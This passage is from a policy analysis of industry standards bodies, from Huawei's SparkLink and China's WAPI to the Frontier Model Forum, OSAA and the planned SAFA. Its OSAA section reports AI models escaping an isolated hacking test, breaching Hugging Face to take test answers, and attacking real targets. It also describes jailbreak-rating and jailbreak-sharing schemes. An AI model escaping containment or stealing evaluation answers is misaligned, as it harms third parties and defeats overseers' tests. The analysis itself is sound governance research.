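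By August 2026, companies had shipped over 100 million products with SparkLink. But Zignani found that almost all the high-volume devices came from Huawei and that no chip maker outside mainland China had developed a SparkLink chip. Most chips for the low-energy version also support Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or both. Huawei has thus added its own standard while keeping the standards its customers need to connect to other companies' products.

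SparkLink's origin may also limit its growth. Many people see it as a Huawei technology, which could put off rival phone makers in China and abroad. Zignani lists this among the main obstacles, along with continued improvements in Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. *NearLink looks to chip vendors to expand beyond Huawei ecosystem* (DIGITIMES, November 2026) reported that the alliance was trying to win over other smartphone brands, and that support from chip makers such as MediaTek, STMicroelectronics and NXP would be critical.

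The exclusion's effect is harder to judge. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth bodies had readmitted Huawei more than a year before the alliance began, so Huawei did not need a new standard to regain a vote. But the episode had shown that a decision in Washington could take that vote away overnight. SESEC describes NearLink as part of China's long-term pursuit of technological autonomy, which began well before 2019, so the exclusion may have brought forward a rival standard that China would have wanted anyway.

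### WAPI and the earlier dispute over wireless security

WAPI, a Chinese standard for securing wireless networks, is evidence for that possibility. China issued it in 2003, when Wi-Fi's original security method was known to be weak. WAPI kept Wi-Fi's basic design but replaced the part that checks who may connect and encrypts their data.

The Chinese government planned to require WAPI in wireless devices sold in China. It shared the encryption method with only a small group of Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them. The US government and American chip makers objected, and Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China rather than meet the deadline. In April 2004, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

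China then sought international approval for WAPI through ISO and IEC. In 2006 their national members rejected it and approved a competing security standard from IEEE. Chinese officials accused IEEE of unfair tactics, while critics of WAPI pointed out that outside experts had long been unable to check its encryption method because it was secret. Both complaints could have merit, since a committee can have good reasons to reject a proposal and still treat it unfairly.

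WAPI survived in China because regulators there could still decide which phones to approve. From 2009 they allowed phones with Wi-Fi if the phones also supported WAPI. Apple and other foreign manufacturers added WAPI to the models they sold in China, and owners could use either standard.

### Why the outsiders responded differently

The four outsiders had very different resources.

| Outsider | Home market | Allies | State backing | Need for access abroad | Response |
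|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Head | Hard to reach without the Code's approval | 390 voters at the NFPA meeting | None | Not an issue in the case | Contested the norm in court and won approval later |
| Radiant Burners | Closed wherever members refused to supply gas | None mentioned in the case | None | Not an issue in the case | Contested the norm in court |
| WAPI's sponsors | Very large | A group of Chinese companies | Strong, including rules on which phones could be sold | High for exporters | Forked Wi-Fi's security |
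| Huawei | Very large | More than 1,200 alliance members, but no foreign chip makers | State-linked institutes in the alliance and work on national standards | High | Complied with existing standards and wrote a rival |

The two American companies needed approval in the market where they sold, so a rival norm would have been useless to them. Inspectors and insurers, for example, would not have accepted a new electrical code from Indian Head. Both companies therefore tried to change the existing system instead of complying, forking or writing a rival norm. A lawsuit is a realistic option only where courts will hear an outsider's complaint and the outsider is able to wait for a ruling. Indian Head's product was in the Code long before the Supreme Court ruled.

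WAPI's sponsors and Huawei could start with Chinese customers and count on some state help, but they also needed to sell abroad, so they didn't abandon the established standards. This fits the theory that a rival norm needs someone to pay its set-up costs. The cases can't show which condition matters most, because both Chinese outsiders had a large home market, domestic allies and state support, while the American companies had little of any of these. A firm with a large market and no state backing would be a more informative comparison.

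Allies seem to have affected how far the new standards spread more than whether they started. SparkLink has hundreds of members but depends on one company for most of its sales. A long membership list can therefore make a rival norm look more widely adopted than it is. The number of products from firms other than the sponsor is a better measure of adoption. For an AI safety norm, the equivalent would be the number of independent developers that change how they test their models.

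The document-format and wireless cases concern compatibility standards, and a rival safety norm should be easier to start. SparkLink works only when both devices have its chips, whereas a single AI developer can write a testing rule and follow it immediately. Chinese AI developers, which have made safety commitments of their own, also have a large home market.

Following two norms at once may be harder for AI developers than for phone makers. A phone can support both WAPI and ordinary Wi-Fi security and switch between them. An AI developer can run two sets of tests on the same model, but if one norm would allow a release and the other would not, the developer must follow the stricter norm everywhere, break it, or sell different versions in different countries.

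## The record of AI consortia, their members and the developers outside them

The evidence from AI is much thinner than the evidence from chemical plants or wireless standards. The Frontier Model Forum is little more than three years old. Apart from the Forum's own publications, the record consists mainly of scorecards that grade companies on what they disclose and pledges that members and outsiders have signed or refused to sign.

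### What the Frontier Model Forum publishes

The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the testimony to Congress of its executive director, Meserole. Each firm has one seat on the board, and at least four of the six directors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work in policy or public affairs. The Forum is small, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, the latter equivalent to $500,000 per member.

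The Frontier Model Forum makes most of what it writes freely available to anyone. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. The technical reports explain how to carry out a safety framework, the document in which a developer describes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The briefs cover narrower subjects, such as testing models in several languages and securing AI agents.

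Outsiders can therefore follow the Forum's guidance without joining, but they have less say in writing it. Experts from outside the member firms attended its regular meetings on biological risks, which informed three briefs. One brief, from May 2025, describes a threshold of biological ability above which a model may need further tests or stronger safeguards. The Forum presents the threshold as an emerging industry consensus, but if that means a consensus among its members, it leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer.

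In November 2026 the Forum released something closer to a measurement standard, a method for scoring jailbreaks that could help with cyber attacks. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a rating that combines four scores: how much ability the attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared the framework to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rank software flaws. Without a shared scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, or fix a trivial one before a serious one.

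Anyone may comment on the framework until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will review the comments with its members. Outsiders therefore comment formally after members have agreed on a first version, much as they do at the European committee JTC 21. They may have more influence here, though, because a rating scale, like other shared test methods, is more useful to members when outsiders adopt it. The Forum also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The results will be more informative than the endorsements in the announcement, which came from executives at every member firm except Meta.

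The Forum's research money reaches outsiders too. In late 2023, its four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Its makers have made it available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academics. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing and the Forum took over. The Forum, an industry body, now runs a fund whose purposes include independent evaluation of its members' products.

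### What only members receive

In March 2025 the six members agreed to exchange information that they do not publish. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or act autonomously.

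By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. They also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum says the exchange supported members' efforts to improve their safeguards, but the update contains no figures and no example of a safeguard that a company changed as a result.

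This exchange is the main benefit the Forum can withhold from outsiders, so it may give them a reason to meet the entry criteria, as exclusion did for rejected players in the experiments. But a developer that never hears about a jailbreak can't fix it, and the people harmed may have no connection to the developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. That would help protect the public, though it would remove one reason to join.

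Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those made public, those shared with trusted experts, and those a company keeps private. The proposal reflected the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member firms, which have both commercial and safety reasons to prefer keeping results private.

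Private exchange also does little for public oversight. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats the three activities in its title as complementary tools with different purposes, and warns that mixing them up could produce mechanisms too narrow for meaningful oversight. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating entirely new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster. That is plausible, but members control who takes part in the Forum's own channel.

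### How members scored on the White House commitments

The most direct comparison of members with non-members is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues. They scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. One indicator is whether a company pays or otherwise rewards people who report unsafe behaviour in its systems. A company earned the point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it did.

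Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so many of the judgements were evidently difficult. Wang and colleagues blame this partly on vague promises, such as a general commitment to "protecting children".

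The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The table shows their results on four of the commitments and on all 30 indicators. The averages for members and non-members on each commitment are calculated from the published scores.

| Company | Adversarial testing | Securing model weights | Rewards for reporting flaws | Public reporting | All indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
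| OpenAI | 100% | 67% | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Google | 67% | 33% | 50% | 86% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 67% | 100% | 71% | 73% |
| Amazon | 33% | 33% | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 50% | 71% | 67% |
| Average of six members | 67% | 44% | 75% | 81% | 74% |
| Average of ten non-members | 17% | 0% or 10% | 10% | 54% | 41% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The study's headline average for this commitment is 17%, with 11 companies on zero. Those 11 include Palantir, a data-analysis company, but the study's detailed tables give it full marks, which would raise the average to 23%. Meta also scored zero. It released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so protecting them mattered less to Meta than to its rivals, but the commitment also covered weights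 not yet released.

Members' practices also varied widely. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for all the kinds of risk the commitment named, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government. On adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, the chip maker NVIDIA outscored two members of the Forum, Amazon and Microsoft. At the end of 2024, some Forum members had published little evidence of following any common norm on these points.

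### Why the scores do not show an effect of membership

Part of the gap between members and non-members is circular, because one indicator gave credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies earned that point, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Dropping the indicator would make little difference, leaving members with an average of 74% and non-members with 42%.

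Early signing is a more serious problem because the early signers and the Forum's members are almost the same companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September, and six of the seven were, or later became, Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. That might suggest that membership mattered more than early signing, but Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so the company was not a typical case when it was scored.

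Members are also mostly very large companies that train frontier models. Large firms can pay people to write and publish the safety documents that the researchers scored. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last with 13%. However, Apple signed a year after the first group and had only five months before the scoring ended. Several other non-members, such as Salesforce, mainly built products on top of AI models, and Wang and colleagues accept that some commitments made little sense for such companies.

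The Forum's entry criteria also create a selection effect. The four founders averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only seven months, scored 67% each. Longer membership may have raised the founders' scores, or the most careful companies may have founded the Forum. Scores for Amazon and Meta from before May 2024 would help separate these explanations, especially alongside scores for similar companies that never joined. An earlier review by *MIT Technology Review* covered the first seven signers after one year, but it relied on brief replies from the companies and gave no comparable scores.

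The scores also measure disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but does not disclose how may score too low. Other scores may be too high, because companies that made no images or audio earned points for labelling AI-generated images and audio. Wang and colleagues gave credit for the minimum step they thought met a commitment, even when a company's other conduct suggested otherwise.

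### A second scorecard, and a member that moved

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, publishes safety grades for AI companies twice a year. Independent reviewers assess the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the purpose as making safety practices comparable so that companies face pressure to improve. The newest edition covers nine developers, four of them members of the Frontier Model Forum. The table compares their ranks with those Fortune (2025) reported for the previous edition.

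| Company | Member of the Forum | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | 5 | 5 or 6 |
| Alibaba | No | 8 | 5 or 6 |
| xAI | No | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | No | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | 9 |

In July 2026 the four Forum members ranked in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) took the top four places, which looks like the pattern in the White House scores. Seven months earlier, two non-members had ranked above Meta. Meta then rose and xAI fell below it. Membership alone can't explain that change, because Meta belonged to the Forum throughout and xAI never did. The index gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

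Even the highest-graded companies did poorly in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic's grade was a C+, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), gave no company more than a D for its plans to control AI systems more capable than people. The grades depend on what the reviewers value. They also draw on public documents and a survey, which only five of the eight companies answered in the 2025 edition, so a secretive company may look worse than it is.

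The index's reviewers also found that all four Forum members it covers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Membership did not stop them from retreating, but this does not make them worse than outsiders, because developers that never promised to pause had nothing to withdraw.

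### Did outsiders copy the members' safety frameworks?

Safety frameworks offer a better test of whether norms spread, because researchers can compare the texts and their dates. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. All three belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but they created the norm individually, since the Forum's own brief on what a framework should contain came only in November 2024.

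Governments then helped to spread it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. All six members of the Forum signed, as did ten outsiders: Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

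A December 2025 comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the resulting frameworks from 12 companies, including the six members of the Forum and six outsiders (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI). In most of the frameworks, the developer names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, tests its models, and promises stronger security and safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Many also describe when the company would stop deploying or developing a model.

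Outsiders thus adopted a norm that members had begun, but the dates suggest that the Forum had little influence on this. Three members (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) and three non-members (Cohere, G42 and xAI) all published their frameworks in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. The deadline set at the Seoul summit explains this timing better than membership does. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in the same week as the summit, so the two influences are almost impossible to separate in their case. METR also promoted such policies and advised several of the companies, which may explain some of the similarity between the frameworks.

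Several outsiders changed the parts that determine how strict a framework is:

- **xAI** set numerical limits on specific tests. Its August 2025 version, for example, aimed for a model that lied less than half the time on a test of honesty.
- **Magic**, a small developer of coding models, tied its full programme of dangerous-capability tests to a score of 50% on a public coding benchmark.
- **Naver**, a South Korean company, planned to reassess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold.
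- **Cohere**, which sells mainly to businesses, concentrated on risks in its customers' use of its models and gave less weight to catastrophic ones.

These are separate versions of the members' norm, and they were easy to make because the Seoul commitments let each company write its own framework. The Forum's members also set different thresholds from one another. An outsider can check a precise number such as xAI's more easily than a general promise, but the number can still be lenient, so the wording alone does not show which versions are stricter.

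### China's own commitments

Six of the ten outsiders that signed in Seoul, including Zhipu, do not appear in METR's comparison. Zhipu did sign a second pledge in December 2024, however, when it and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A research institute under the Chinese industry ministry helps lead the alliance, so the alliance is less independent of government than the Frontier Model Forum.

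The Chinese commitments overlap with those from Seoul and the White House. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models adversarially before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. They did not promise to define intolerable risk or hold back a model that posed it, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul text.

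Whether the alliance's text counts as a rival norm or a fork depends partly on definitions. The alliance has its own members and wrote its own text, but much of the content is familiar, and a company can follow both this text and the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed both. Most of the other Chinese signatories had no part in the Seoul commitments, so the domestic text extended some of the same practices to companies that the international one did not cover. Signing does not show how far a company carries out those practices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers placed Z.ai and Alibaba above xAI and Mistral, and DeepSeek just below xAI, so the ranking does not divide cleanly between Chinese and Western outsiders.

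### The European code and the companies that refused

The EU's AI Act calls for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI show that they meet the law's requirements. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. Model developers had more access than other participants because they also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the work.

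The experts produced three drafts before the final code appeared in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the law, while those that refuse must still comply and demonstrate it another way.

Among the Forum's members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Among developers outside the Forum, Cohere, IBM and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

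Meta's and xAI's choices do not fit the idea that whether a company joins strict groups depends on how careful it is. Meta had accepted the Forum's entry criteria and the Seoul commitments but objected to a text that carried legal weight and that developers did not control. xAI had stayed outside the Forum but accepted the European chapter closest to the Forum's subject.

In the year after the code appeared, Meta rose to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI fell to seventh with a failing grade, and Mistral, which had signed everything, came last. Ranking the three by what they had signed would have produced almost the reverse order, which is a reason not to judge companies by their signatures. But the index does not measure compliance with the code, and three companies are far too few to show that signing has no effect. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on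 these models began only in August 2026, so the code has had little time to work as a legal instrument.

### The Partnership on AI and its civil-society members

The Partnership on AI has a much broader membership than the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it soon admitted universities, news organisations and civil-society groups. Non-profit members came to outnumber companies. Four of the five founding companies now also belong to the Forum, so these four have worked on AI norms under two very different membership rules.

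The two bodies have produced different kinds of norms. In 2019 the Partnership published a report on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It warned American courts against using such software to decide whom to detain, and set minimum requirements for places that used it anyway. In 2023 the Partnership published a framework for labelling and responsibly using AI-generated media. It asks the framework's backers, which included OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, for public case studies of how they apply it. Its guidance for developers of large models, also from 2023, varies with a model's capability and how openly the developer releases it. That resembles Gilligan's proposal to give different parties different obligations.

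These subjects affect courts, publishers and ordinary users, while the Forum concentrates on weapons, cyber attacks and the security of models. The Partnership's broader membership may have widened its agenda, but the founders also gave the two bodies different purposes. The Partnership's report criticizing software used in courts did little harm to its technology members, since few of them sold such software.

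Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. Its resignation letter said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, but the Partnership had not endorsed one. Some members sold such technology, so the Partnership, which sought agreement among all its members, was unlikely to support a ban.

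The complaint comes from one dissatisfied member, and other non-profits stayed, but it illustrates that a membership list doesn't show how much influence each member has. Access Now belonged to the Partnership but saw no sign that its presence changed what companies did. The Bangladeshi unions had votes and a contract that courts could enforce, whereas the Partnership's recommendations are voluntary. A civil-society member that cannot block or enforce decisions can still leave publicly. The organisation then loses some credibility, but the member also gives up whatever influence it had.

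## Competing AI safety coalitions

Several other groups of companies now write safety norms alongside the Frontier Model Forum. The AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance (OSAA) are consortia, and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would be one if it launches. Leading developers have also accepted two sets of commitments, one brokered by the White House and one by a British charity. Most of these groups are too new to have measurable effects, but their membership lists and texts allow some comparison.

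### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, five months after the Forum. It began with more than 50 members, including the chip makers AMD and Intel, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, NASA, and universities in several countries. None of the Forum's four founders took part.

The AI Alliance's members wanted to develop AI in the open, including models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that openness lets more people find a model's flaws. Many also had a commercial reason to favour openness. Meta gave its models away, IBM sold services for running such models, and AMD and Intel sold the chips. The alliance did not require applicants to build frontier models or show a record of safety reviews.

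The coalition's safety work has consisted mainly of benchmarks, evaluation tools and guides. Its members would find it harder to accept a rule on when to withhold a model, because nobody can recall open weights after release. But the founders chose both the members and the purpose, so the membership may not have caused its focus on these subjects.

Meta later joined the Forum while remaining in the AI Alliance. A developer can share jailbreaks with the Forum and publish benchmarks with the AI Alliance, whereas the two Unix alliances of 1988 competed to set a single standard.

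### OSAA and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an unknown attacker broke into Hugging Face. The company tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that two of its own models had carried out the attack. They had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers.

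Nvidia announced OSAA six days later with about two dozen founding members, including Hugging Face, IBM, Cisco, Cloudflare, Salesforce and Thinking Machines Lab. The alliance's mission is to give defenders open tools they can trust and control.

OSAA's members therefore disagree with the closed developers about what is safe, not only about how strict to be. Blocking requests about hacking is meant to keep a model from helping attackers, but the same safeguard hindered Hugging Face when it was the victim of a breach. Red Hat, an OSAA member that sells open-source software, argues that open models were critical to resolving the breach and that broad access to defensive tools spreads security. The breach supports that argument, but it is one case, and attackers can download the same models. Nvidia also benefits when more organisations run their own models, because many of them buy its chips.

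By 4 August, OSAA had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. OSAA added about 100 members in eight days, so it presumably asks little of them at entry. Many members use AI models but do not train advanced ones, so the number of members is a poor guide to how much advanced AI development the alliance covers.

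### How SAFE would work

OSAA's first proposed norm is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation published the draft in August 2026 and invited public comments. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) gives the aim as helping organisations learn confidentially from one another's incidents.

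Under the proposal, the process has four steps:

1. An organisation confidentially reports a security incident, an agent's misbehaviour or a near miss.
2. The alliance analyses the report.
3. It notifies anyone affected and flags failures that recur across its membership.
4. It issues recommendations based on the incidents.

Including near misses should help, since they are probably more common than serious accidents and less embarrassing to admit. Confidentiality also makes reporting less risky, though the public may never learn what happened. But filing reports still takes work, and SAFE has announced no penalty for failing to report.

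OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers behind two of that summer's best-known incidents, are also outside the alliance. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

Broad membership partly makes up for their absence, because victims can report too. Hugging Face could have told SAFE about the stolen credentials and compromised servers, but not that the attacker was an escaped AI model, which it didn't know until OpenAI said so. A reporting scheme needs both the victim's account and the developer's to explain such an incident.

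### SAFA's origins as a federal proposal

On 14 July 2026, two weeks before OSAA's launch, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokers. At first, developers would voluntarily share models with the new body up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

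Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter regulation than Hassabis, who preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Amodei's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration because a government agency would have the power to block a model's release from the first day.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that the White House soon began reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft lacked support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), the fullest summary of the original reporting, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly objected. Both explanations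 may be right. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, SAFA, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 6 December there was no public sign that it had started.

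### What SAFA would do, and for whom

According to 李, SAFA's planners intend it to:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- certify independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had enough resources. SAFA's standards would be voluntary, according to now財經's *谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and its enforcement powers remain unknown.

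SAFA's membership rule is also unsettled. SAFA would decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need evaluation. The planners did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round. If those developers' models later became capable enough to fall under the standards, the developers might face rules they had no part in writing.

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere has a reason to complain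 because it competes with the three companies planning SAFA, but its question about participation is fair regardless of its motive.

### Why FINRA can discipline its members

FINRA resembles a consortium in that its members fund it and follow rules it writes, but its power comes from a federal law that requires almost every firm dealing in securities with the American public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally loses the right to do that business.

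The law also limits FINRA. It must generally admit any registered broker that meets the legal conditions, so members cannot simply shut out a competitor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rule changes and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members.

SAFA as planned would have none of this legal support. A broker that refuses to join FINRA loses its whole business, so nearly any compliance cost is worth paying, while a developer that ignored SAFA might lose some customers or reputation. The three planners could try to increase that loss by refusing to deal with nonmembers, but they would risk an antitrust suit.

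Even if Congress passed a law, compulsory membership would be harder to apply to AI developers than to brokers. A broker needs access to American customers, which the government can withdraw. A foreign developer can put a model's weights online for anyone to copy, and excluding that developer from the market would not delete the copies. The law might still apply to the American companies that host the model or build products on it.

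### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, days after the news about SAFA, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". All the signatories except Nvidia and xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

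The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also agreed to give oversight staff enough authority, submit to independent audits, and have an independent board committee review progress. The signatories announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

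In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX among the six companies instead of xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should aim to convene its board committee by then.

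These steps are easy to check, but a company could complete them without making a model safer. For example, no deadline applies to the auditors' work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

Each company can also choose its own auditor, so it could look for a friendly one, as sponsors do in Lerner and Tirole's model. SAFA's planned certification of auditors would limit that choice if the developers who run SAFA set a demanding test.

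### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy discussions, then led confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the principles say AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans must always control it, and developers must address potential existential risks. Other principles concern the environment, work and the fair sharing of benefits.

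It is unclear exactly which companies have committed to the Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as contributors, along with people from government, universities and civil society. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, describes all of those companies except Amazon as signatories.

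The principles do not specify how a developer should test a model or when to delay its release. This may be more because the Ditchley Foundation did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation than because of a failure to agree.

### Did the wider groups agree to less?

The table compares the five groups. SAFA's entry describes its planners' intentions, not an agreed text.

| Group | Members or signatories | Main demands | Enforcement |
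|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance (2023) | More than 50 at launch, including IBM, Meta, AMD, Intel and universities | Cooperation on open models, benchmarks and tools | No known penalty for poor safety practice |
| OSAA (July 2026) | More than 120 by August, including Nvidia, IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face | Sharing open tools; confidential incident reports proposed | None announced |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as planners | Outside testing before release, incident reporting, certified auditors | Undecided |
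| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside audits, board review | None announced; deadlines from December |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Reported signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten general principles | None announced |

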